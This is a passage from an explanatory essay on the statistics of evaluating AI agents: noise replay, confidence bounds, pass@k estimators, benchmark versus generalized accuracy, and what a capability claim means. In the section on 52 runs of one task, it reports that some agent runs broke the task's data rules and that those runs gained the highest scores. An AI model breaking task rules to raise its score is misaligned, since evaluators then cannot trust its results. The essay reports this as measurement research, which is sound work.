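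A model's win rate over a rival therefore depends on how the tester pairs their runs, even when each model's own chances stay the same. A single model's chance of passing doesn't have this problem because it involves no pairing.

### When the same token means something else

Replaying noise favours the token that came out before, even if the new prompt gives that token a different meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure game. An agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. A Gumbel-max replay makes "2" more likely in the lion scene than it would be in a fresh run, so the agent's choice to hide from the bear raises the predicted chance that it confronts the lion.

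The same thing could happen in the multiple-choice test if the new prompt listed the answers in a different order. A model that had correctly answered "B" would be more likely to write "B" again, even if B was now wrong.

Pona and colleagues propose keeping the meaning of the choice fixed instead. They first classify what the agent did, for example as cautious or brave. They then work out how it would probably have behaved in the new scene and choose an action that fits. In one test, they edited GPT-2 XL to write biographies more like those of women and checked whether the people in them kept their professions. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases when they replayed the noise for each token, but in only 4% with their own method. However, they designed their method to preserve the profession, so it was bound to do well on this measure.

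Their criticism shows that a token-by-token replay is often a poor guide to an agent's character, but not that the replay gives a false answer. If the agent's program really uses Gumbel-max and the recorded noise leads to "2" in the lion scene, then the agent would have faced the lion with that noise, however odd that looks. People who ask what an agent would have done may mean either what this program would have written with this noise or what a cautious agent would have done, and these are different questions.

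In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) apply the method to writing that didn't come from a language model. They wanted to show students improved versions of their own work that still resembled the originals. Their program infers the noise that would have made a model write the student's text, then replays that noise with a prompt asking for a higher or lower mark. Four teachers compared the results with rewrites from a model that had been asked to make minimal edits. When they thought one version was closer to the student's text, they chose the replayed one 62% of the time.

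This may be useful for teaching, but it doesn't show what the student would have written. Students don't choose words by adding Gumbel noise to scores, and McNichols and colleagues describe the method as "a modeling choice rather than a discovered structure". They also multiply the noise by 0.1 or less during the replay, which has the same effect on the sampler as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 or less, so the replay isn't exact even for the model.

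### When the engineer's claim has an answer

If the engineer has the weights, the sampler's code and the saved noise, she can calculate whether the model would have passed, provided she also fixes the details of the arithmetic that can vary with server load.

Even if nobody saved the noise, the claim is still true or false, because the noise had particular values when the run took place. Similarly, a run either passed or failed even if a disk failure destroyed its score. For a Gumbel-max sampler, 0.56 is how confident the engineer should be that the failed run would have passed.

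If she knows only the probabilities, perhaps because a provider publishes them but not its code, she can't settle on 0.56. Any figure from 0.2 to 1 fits what she knows, and more runs won't narrow that range. The claim is still determinate if the provider's program combines a prompt with noise in some definite way. But a physical device could produce A, B or C directly, by a chance process with no separate noise to carry over to the new prompt. We could still describe the device with an equation containing noise, but several equations would fit, and nothing in the device would make one of them correct. Only a primitive counterfact could then settle what the device would have written.

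If the engineer leaves out the words "given how the dice fell", she may no longer be holding the noise fixed. This makes little difference if the program chose its seed before it received the prompt, because the seed is then part of the history that the nearest worlds share with ours. With quantum noise drawn after the prompt arrived, it is less clear that the same numbers would have come up. If they would not have, her claim is just another claim about a fresh run.

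Even a complete record of the noise may be too short for the new prompt. If the model stopped after 200 tokens with the old prompt but would have needed 300 with the new one, the original run never drew the noise for the last 100. Those draws are still determinate if the noise came from a pseudorandom generator, which would have continued in a fixed way. A quantum source has no fixed continuation, so the replay can show how the answer would have begun but not whether it would have passed.

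## What do repeated runs of a test establish about the runs not made?

A tester who has the saved noise and the sampler's code can determine how one particular run would have gone under another prompt. Most testers have neither, so they run the model several times and count the passes.

Suppose a model takes a test ten times and passes every time. Its observed pass rate is 1, but its chance of passing each run may be lower. If the runs are independent, a model with a 0.9 chance of passing each one passes all ten about 35% of the time. That figure falls to about 11% for a 0.8 chance and about 0.1% for a 0.5 chance, so ten passes are strong evidence against a chance as low as 0.5.

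Testers often draw the line at 5%. They rule out every pass chance that would have made ten passes less than 5% likely. The lowest pass chance left is the one for which

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = ¹⁰√0.05 ≈ 0.741.

Statisticians call this figure a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. It is one-sided because it rules out only low values. The same calculation works for any unbroken series of passes:

| Passes in a row | Lower bound on the pass chance |
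|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

After *n* passes in a row, with *n* above about thirty, the 95% lower confidence bound on the pass chance is close to 1 − 3/*n*. The model in the original example ran once and passed, which at that confidence level rules out only pass chances below 0.05. Supporting a pass chance of at least 0.99 takes 299 straight passes.

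A single failure lowers the bound considerably in a short series. If one of ten runs fails, the bound falls from 0.74 to about 0.61.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent and have the same chance of passing. They concern only that chance, not whether an eleventh run would pass.

### What the 95% is a probability of

The 95% applies to the procedure for calculating bounds. If testers use the procedure repeatedly, at least 95% of the bounds they calculate will be true. It doesn't follow that any particular bound is 95% likely to be true, such as the bound that puts the model's pass chance above 0.74. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this mistaken inference the fundamental confidence fallacy.

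Suppose a company tests 1,000 agents ten times each. Unknown to the company, 990 of the agents have a 0.7 chance of passing each run, and the other ten have a 0.95 chance. About 28 of the weaker agents and six of the stronger ones will pass all ten runs. The lower bound of 0.74 is false for those 28 weaker agents. Every other agent gets a true bound, so about 97% of the company's bounds are true. But among the 34 agents that passed all ten runs, the bound is false for about 82%.

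Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, considered whether the true value has a 95% probability of lying in a 95% confidence interval that somebody has already calculated, and wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative". Many people think it does. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies of how people read statistics, found this error in every group that researchers had tested, including people with long experience.

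So a tester who makes ten runs and reports a 95% confidence bound of 0.74 on the pass chance relies on two sets of imaginary repetitions. She uses the pass chance to predict further runs of the model. The 95% describes what would happen if she repeated the whole ten-run experiment many times, which she does not plan to do. A defender of hypothetical frequentism would have to define the 95% by an endless series of ten-run experiments, and would then face the same problems with endless series.

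She can avoid some of this because the repetitions needn't be of the same experiment. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* describes Neyman's guarantee as covering intervals that people calculate repeatedly "in valid applications", and those applications can be tests of different models on different tasks. A laboratory that calculates thousands of bounds a year has a real series, and about 95% or more of its bounds should be true if its assumptions hold each time.

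Someone who believes in single-case chances doesn't need a series. Before the ten runs, the chance that they would give a false bound was at most 0.05. For a model with a 0.9 chance of passing, it was zero, because ten runs can't give a bound above 0.741. The chance of a false bound is highest, at nearly 0.05, for a model whose chance of passing is just under 0.741.

To get a probability for the next run, a tester has to start with an opinion about which pass chances are likely. Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule is for people who start by treating every pass chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After ten passes in ten runs, they should give the next run a probability of 11/12, or about 0.92, of passing, and ten more passes in a row a probability of 11/21, or about 0.52. But someone who knew the mix of agents at the imaginary company would give the next run only about 0.74. Neither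 person has miscalculated, because these probabilities are degrees of belief about a rerun, and the ten passes they both saw don't determine them alone.

### How to estimate pass@k and pass^k

Tests of agents usually involve many problems, with few runs of each. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a model, a scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools) and a temperature setting, and ran each combination ten times on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. An agent's results varied enough between runs that small improvements are hard to detect.

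If an old agent solves 31% of the problems in one run and a new agent solves 33%, the difference may be due to chance. With a typical amount of variation, a tester needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of two percentage points. Detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36 runs of each, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

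Ten runs per problem are also enough to estimate pass@5 and pass^5 without assuming that the problems are equally hard. Suppose an agent passed *c* of its *m* runs on a problem. The standard estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *m*. If the agent passed seven of ten runs, there are 252 ways to choose five of them. In 21 of those groups all five runs passed, so the estimate of pass^5 is 21/252, or about 0.083. Every group contains at least one pass, because only three runs failed, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1. The tester does this for each problem and then averages over the benchmark.

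Raising the pass rate to the fifth power is simpler but gives 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, which is about twice the other estimate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut overestimates on average. It amounts to choosing the five runs with replacement, so the same pass can count several times. Five different runs out of ten independent ones are as good as five fresh runs, so the formula with C(c, k) is right on average.

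The estimate can still be badly wrong for one problem. An agent that passed all ten runs gets an estimate of 1 for pass^5, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't show that the pass chance is 1. If the pass chance is at its lower bound of 0.741, pass^5 is 0.741⁵, or about 0.22.

The formulas also can't estimate results over more runs than somebody made, so a company with ten runs needs another method to predict whether an agent would succeed sixty times in a row. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) compares two ways of predicting results over sixty attempts from five. One treats each task's pass rate as its pass chance, and its predictions missed by an average of 13 to 15 percentage points. The other first estimates how pass chances are spread across all the tasks, and its predictions missed by 1.4 to 6.6 points. The simpler method did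 better on two of the three sets of tasks when predicting results over no more attempts than the testers had made.

The improvement comes from using runs on other tasks as evidence. An agent that passed all five runs of one task is less likely to have been lucky if it nearly always passes or nearly always fails on each of the others. This is reasonable, but the prediction about reruns of one task then depends on which other tasks the tester happened to include.

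### What 34.4% leaves out

One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested uses DeepSWE-preview, a Qwen model with extra training for coding. It is the agent mentioned earlier that solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run and 15.5% of them five times out of five. Retries also helped it less than its average suggests. With a 0.344 chance on every problem, it would solve a given problem at least once in five runs with probability

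1 − 0.656⁵ ≈ 0.88,

but its measured pass@5 was only 52.9%. Some other ways of getting nearly the same average show why:

| Pass chances on the problems | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.344 on every problem | 34.4% | 88% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 on three quarters, 0.8 on the rest | 35% | 75% | 8% |
| DeepSWE-preview, as measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| 1 on 34.4% of problems, 0 on the rest | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

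When the problems differ more in difficulty, a retry helps less and success repeats more often. Someone who saw only the 34.4% figure couldn't tell which of these rows was closest to the truth.

The choice between average pass rate and pass@20, the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 runs, can change the result of a comparison. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement training on about 500 business tasks. The retrained version had a higher average pass rate in all five business areas, but its pass@20 was almost the same as before. It seems to have become more reliable mainly on tasks that the older version already solved sometimes.

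### Which runs are evidence about this one?

Suppose a programmer wants to know the chance that the agent would solve a problem it has never been run on. The problem concerns Django, a framework for building websites, and the fix involves several files. In past tests, say, the agent solved 34% of all problems, 45% of Django problems and 10% of problems that involved several files, but no test included a Django problem that involved several files. Which rate should the programmer use?

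This is the reference class problem, which arose earlier with a booking site that works better on weekdays than on Sundays. The past problems in a narrower class are more like the new one, but there are fewer of them. There are no runs yet in the class that matters most, which contains only runs on this problem with the same settings.

It is hard to say whether any description of a person is the right one for determining their chance of living to 80. The question is easier for a language model. If the test involves only writing text, the weights, prompt, sampling settings and marking rule fix a single value for the pass chance formula. The 34%, 45% and 10% figures are competing evidence about that value. The programmer may be unable to choose between them, but her question has a definite answer, which she could estimate by running the agent on the problem.

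Predictions are easier to test across many problems than on one. Suppose one forecaster always uses the rate for the program concerned and another uses the rate for the number of files. If they disagree strongly about hundreds of problems, testers can run the agent on those problems and see whose predictions come closer. At least one forecaster will be shown wrong about that group. A single run on a single problem rules out almost no prediction between 0 and 1.

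### Fifty-two runs of one task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka avoided mixing easy and hard problems by running each of their six agent-model pairings 52 times on a single task. They gave each agent a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and asked it to improve the program. They scored the resulting program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one. Runs don't pass or fail, so the experiment measures how much quality varies between runs, not the chance of passing.

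After the researchers excluded runs that broke the rules, the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095. A single pairing's scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so luck mattered more than the choice of pairing.

They then worked out what a tester with only three runs of each pairing would have concluded. For two pairings that used the same model, they compared the average of every possible set of three runs from one with the average of every possible set of three from the other. The weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons. They estimated that detecting the largest differences they saw between agents on the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

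"Weaker" here means having the lower average over roughly fifty runs, and that average also depends on luck. On one model, for example, the agents OpenCode and Hermes averaged 0.7400 and 0.7379. Runs vary so much that two equally good agents could easily differ by that amount. So for the closest pairs, some of the three-run comparisons that seem wrong may have put the better agent first.

Small samples also miss rare behavior. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. Two pairings never broke the rules in their 52 runs. By the same reasoning as for ten straight passes, this is compatible with up to a 5.6% chance of a violation on each run for either pairing. A team that made only three runs would probably have seen no violations from any pairing.

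### Is it still the same test next week?

For a hosted model, the stated conditions of a test usually include a model name, but the build behind that name can change between runs.

Suppose a provider switches between two builds from week to week, using each half the time. One build has a 0.98 chance of passing a test and the other has a 0.4 chance, so the chance in a randomly chosen week is 0.69. A tester who makes all ten runs in one such week has about a 41% chance of seeing ten passes. She would then report a lower bound of 0.74, using a procedure that was supposed to give a false bound at most 5% of the time. If her claim is about the service in general, that bound is too high, because the true chance is 0.69.

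Her arithmetic is correct, but all ten runs used the same build, so they aren't independent samples of the service. She has ten observations of that build and only one of what the provider does. If she had made each run in a separate, randomly chosen week, all ten would have passed only about 2% of the time.

The tester's claim that the model would pass again may still be true of the build she tested. If she means that it would have passed had she run it once more that afternoon, the nearest possible worlds are ones where the provider was using the same build. But the provider could be using a different build next month, so a longer series of runs on one afternoon doesn't help establish that the model would pass for a customer then. She has to decide which claim she means before choosing how to spread out her runs.

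Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured the service as a customer would find it, and treated any changes at the provider as part of the variation. They tested a larger model a day after the smaller one. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, but the provider might have changed something overnight. In an earlier set of runs, in which the two models overlapped in time, the larger model had scored higher by a similar amount, 0.0075. That makes a change at the provider an unlikely explanation, though the earlier set had fewer than ten runs of each model.

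They also tested the agents' programs on flights from the following year, and only about a third of the improvement over the original program remained. Fifty-two runs had given a precise average for flights from the first year, and no number of further runs on those flights would have revealed the drop.

### New runs or new questions

Testers face a similar choice about the questions in a benchmark. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, publication AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

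The same percentage can serve as an estimate of either, but with different margins of error. To calculate them, we need to separate two kinds of variation. Let *W* be the variation within questions, which is the average of p(1 − p) over the pass chances *p* on the different questions. It is 0 if the model always gets the same result on the same question. Let *B* be the variation between questions, which is the variance of those pass chances. It is 0 if every question is equally hard for the model. With *N* runs on each of *M* questions, the variance of the average score is

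W / (N × M) for benchmark accuracy, and

B / M + W / (N × M) for generalized accuracy.

More runs reduce only the term containing *W*. Even a tester who knew the exact pass chance on every question in the benchmark would still be unsure about other questions, and only more questions can reduce *B*/*M*.

The figures for DeepSWE-preview show how much this matters. Its score on the 500 problems had a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, which implies that *W* is about 0.11. For results that are either a pass or a failure, *W* and *B* always add up to the average pass rate times the average failure rate, here 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.226. That leaves about 0.11 for *B* as well. These values are rough, since ten runs give only a loose estimate of a standard deviation, but they lead to the following 95% margins:

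| Runs per problem | Margin for these 500 problems | Margin for similar problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.9 points | ±4.2 points |
| 10 | ±0.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| Endlessly many | 0 | ±2.9 points |

Going from one run per problem to ten removes most of the uncertainty about the benchmark but only about a quarter of the uncertainty about similar problems. Two agents can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even though their generalized accuracy may be the same. With only one run per problem, a tester can estimate the sum of *W* and *B* but not each separately.

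People calculate margins of error that are too wide as well as ones that are too narrow. NIST's February 2026 announcement, *New Report*, says that a common formula makes the margins for benchmark accuracy too wide because it includes the differences between questions. Milletarì and Kundu describe the opposite mistake, which is to count every run as a new question. In their simulation of twenty tasks with twenty runs each, this gave a standard error of 0.025 for other tasks, when it should have been 0.073. They apply the same calculation to the business scenarios that contain the tasks, so a claim about new scenarios has to allow for differences between scenarios too.

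The split between *W* and *B* also gives information about reruns that the average score doesn't. NIST reports on two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on both, but their results on the table questions varied less from run to run and more from question to question. If a model has just passed one question from each set, the pass on the table question is therefore better evidence that the model would pass the same question again.

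Keller and colleagues recommend a kind of statistical model that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model. It usually gives narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy, but it requires extra assumptions about how difficulty varies. Testers can check some of these against their data.

Each estimate, then, is about a different set of runs that mostly don't exist:

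| Estimate | Runs it is about |
|---|---|
| Pass chance on one problem | More runs of that problem with the same settings |
| Benchmark accuracy | More runs of the same questions |
| Generalized accuracy | Runs of similar questions, including ones nobody has written |
| Performance of a hosted service | Runs on whatever builds the provider will use |

The 95% margin also involves imagined repetitions of the whole evaluation. In these, testers ask the same questions each time if the margin is for benchmark accuracy, and draw a new set each time if it is for generalized accuracy.

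The contents of that new set are much less clear than what another run of an old question would be. The calculation treats the benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger population, but usually nobody drew them from one. Milletarì and Kundu call this "a modeling assumption, not a guarantee", and add that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The weights and settings can fix the agent's chance of passing any question somebody might write, but not how often each kind of question should appear. Suppose the agent would solve 30% of similar problems if "similar" means from the same software projects, and 38% if it means having the same length and style. If nothing the tester has said favours either meaning, it is true that the agent's generalized accuracy is at least 25%, but indeterminate whether it is above 34%.

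## Is saying that a model can do a task a claim about reruns?

People who read test results usually want to know whether the model can do the task, not what its pass rate was. The claim "It can add two-digit numbers" doesn't mention any runs, but it seems to be partly about sums nobody has asked the model to do, because a model that can't add could still get one sum right by luck.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that a model can do a task when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They adapt an analysis of human abilities that goes back at least to G. E. Moore, on which people can do something when they would do it if they tried.

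To make this precise, they count only the network that turns text into scores as the model. The prompt, the temperature, the sampling method and even the seed are background conditions. A task consists of many queries, such as pairs of numbers to add, and a rule for what counts as success. The model can do the task if, under at least one set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across the queries when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. One set of conditions is enough because a bad prompt can hide a capability, just as bad lighting can stop an expert from spotting a forged vase.

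### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin propose a test of behavior that doesn't assume models have intentions. If a model is adding when it answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57, its answer should change if somebody replaces 23 with 24, but not if they reword the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

Suppose the prompt tells the model to write 57 whatever the question. Its answer to 23 + 34 is correct, but it would also write 57 for 24 + 34, so it isn't trying to add. Similarly, a model that has memorized the answers to a benchmark gets new questions wrong.

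Random sampling complicates this test. If a model has a 0.9 chance of writing 57 under either wording, its answer will sometimes change even though the rewording didn't affect that chance. A tester can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities, or by using the same random numbers for both wordings.

In terms of chances, and counting only successes that come from trying,

pass chance = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries).

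Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain what different methods do. Putting worked examples in the prompt helps get a model to try the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Training on human preferences makes a model try harmful tasks less often, but leaves its ability to do them mostly unchanged.

They recommend that evaluators run many queries under several sets of background conditions, throw away the outputs that weren't attempts, and measure how often the rest succeed. To compare two models fairly, evaluators should give each the prompt that suits it best, even if the prompts differ.

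### How reliable is "reliably"?

On this account, to count as able to do a task, a model has to succeed reliably across different queries, not across reruns of the same one. Like any benchmark average, a score of 90 out of 100 sums doesn't show how reliable the model is on any one sum. For a claim about a single test, such as booking a particular flight, we also have to decide what "reliably" means over reruns.

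If saying that a model can do a task means that every rerun would succeed, then a model with a 0.9 chance of passing can't do the task. The same is true of nearly every model that samples its tokens, because softmax gives wrong tokens some probability. Even a model with a 0.999999 chance of getting 2 + 2 right would count as unable to do that sum. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always pick its likeliest token, which helps if those tokens lead to the right answer. But a model with a 0.4 chance of the right answer and a 0.6 chance of one particular wrong answer, each a single token, would then fail every time.

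Treating the seed as a background condition causes the opposite problem. A model with a 0.5 chance of answering each of ten questions correctly gets all ten right with about one seed in 1,024. Someone who tried 10,000 seeds would probably find about ten that work, and could then say that the model reliably succeeds under some conditions. Requiring the model to try doesn't rule this out, since it may be trying every time. A better rule is to fix the temperature and the sampling method but let the seed vary.

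"Reliably" could instead mean that the pass chance is above some threshold. The claim is then determinate whenever the pass chance is precise enough to compare with the threshold, even if nobody ever runs the model. This reading also avoids the contradiction about 299 reruns, because claims about what a model *can* do don't combine the way claims about what it *would* do seem to. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and a model has a 0.9 chance of answering each of two independent questions correctly. We can then say without contradiction that it can reliably answer each question but not both, because its chance of answering both is 0.81.

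However, nothing about the model determines the threshold. Harding and Sharadin say that it depends on the capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful when a person checks its work but unacceptable when nobody does. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI agents, puts the threshold at 98% or more for some tasks.

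One way to choose a threshold is by how long the agent has to work without failing. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that NIST already defines reliability in terms of performing without failure for a given time under given conditions. If an agent makes 20 independent bookings a day and has a 0.9 chance of getting each one right, it has a 12% chance of a day without failures. To raise that to 95%, it needs a chance of about 0.997 on each booking.

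### One success in a thousand runs

Suppose a model succeeds once in a thousand runs. If "can" means that every rerun would succeed, the model can't do the task. It also falls short of any threshold people would normally call reliable, since the 95% upper bound on its chance of success is about 0.005. But it succeeded once, so in some sense it must have been able to do the task.

Harding and Sharadin reply that this sense of "could" concerns only what the circumstances allowed. They imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its prompt and gives every token the same probability. UNIFORM could write the correct answer to any question, but they think it is able to do very little.

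One success in a thousand tries can still be much better than UNIFORM's success rate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM has a 10⁻²⁵⁰ chance of writing any particular 50-token answer. But on a question with four options, random guessing would succeed about 250 times in a thousand, so one success in a thousand would be no sign of ability.

"Can" may still be the right word if most of the failures weren't attempts. These two models have the same pass chance:

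| | Chance that it tries | Chance of success if it tries | Pass chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that usually refuses | 0.00125 | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| Model that always tries | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the model that usually refuses has the capability on Harding and Sharadin's analysis, and the other model doesn't. But a tester who saw only one attempt would have little evidence for the 0.8 figure, and Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on results when a model tries only in a narrow range of cases.

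They also consider a model whose training was so successful that it would never try to write hate speech. They aren't sure that "if it tried, it would succeed" is determinate, because their notion of trying is so thin. The difficulty is smaller for an ordinary sampler, because softmax never gives a text a probability of exactly 0. The model then has a definite chance of success given an attempt, provided it is clear which texts count as attempts. One amendment they consider would also require that the attempt be practically available to the model, which they suggest measuring by its probability. The model that usually refuses might then lack the capability after all.

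"Can" is also reasonable when each answer is easy to check. If a model has a 0.001 chance of finding a proof in each run, and a program can check the result, 3,000 independent runs have about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof. It is then fair to say that the model can find the proof in 3,000 tries.

For a dangerous capability, even a small chance of success on each run may matter. A model with a 0.001 chance per request of giving usable instructions for a weapon would give them about a thousand times in a million requests. Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful capabilities, any situation in which the model succeeds may be a concern. But if a customer needs an agent to book a flight on the first attempt, it is misleading to say that an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts "can book the flight".

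### Half the tasks of a given length

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. In a note published in January 2026, METR puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. This doesn't mean that the model could work alone for almost five hours, and models usually finish much faster than people do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

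A time horizon, like a benchmark average, is a claim about a success rate across tasks, so it doesn't show whether the model would pass any particular task. A model with a 20-hour horizon might always pass the same half of 20-hour tasks and always fail the other half, in which case rerunning a task would never change the result.

METR also warns that a horizon of 20 hours doesn't mean people can hand over every task shorter than that. The January note describes fitting a curve with two parameters, which we can write as

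P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For illustration, if *h* is 20 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on five-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

The 12-minute figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. METR says that nobody can estimate a 99% horizon with present benchmarks, because it would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length. The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors. If 2% were impossible to pass because of marking errors, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

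Even the 50% figure is rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time a task takes people rises from 2 minutes to 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. It is also uncertain how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but would hardly change the rate at which they double.

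### Consistent but wrong

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured consistency separately from accuracy. The university's comment describes a study of 14 models with over 500 benchmark runs and twelve metrics. The published version includes 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The metrics cover consistency, safety, robustness to changes such as reworded prompts, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success.

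The researchers ran each task five times, using 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. If an agent passes a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that passes all five runs of a task gets a consistency score of 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four passes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that always passes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency of 1. If it instead had a 0.7 chance of passing each task, its accuracy would be the same, but its consistency over many runs would be only 0.16. With five runs per task, its average score would be about 0.33, which overstates its consistency.

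Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and hardly any on the assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, so they caution that the results may overstate how reliable agents are at higher temperatures.

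Many models also did worse when the instructions were reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Under Harding and Sharadin's test of trying, if the output changes after such a rewording, that counts as evidence against the model having tried. But the model may have tried both times and had a lower chance of succeeding with the new wording. Evaluators therefore need to report the wording along with the result.

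### Rewording "it would pass"

In its comment to NIST, Princeton University treats a 70% success rate on a task as unreliable, and advises evaluators not to claim reliable capability from a single run. It also recommends saying whether a person will check the agent's work.

Suppose a vendor says of a booking agent, "The model would pass this test." The vendor's testers ran it 60 times and it passed 57 times. They could say this instead:

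> We ran this build of the agent 60 times on one booking task, with the attached prompt, a temperature of 1, a new seed for each run and a saved copy of the booking site. Nobody helped it or corrected its work. It booked the right flight 57 times. If the runs were independent and had the same chance of passing, the 95% lower confidence bound on that chance is 0.87. We have not tested other bookings or the live site.

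A customer who will check every booking may be satisfied with that. But the vendor hasn't shown a pass chance of at least 0.98, which another customer may need. Even 60 passes out of 60 wouldn't have been enough, because showing that at the same confidence level would take 149 passes in a row.
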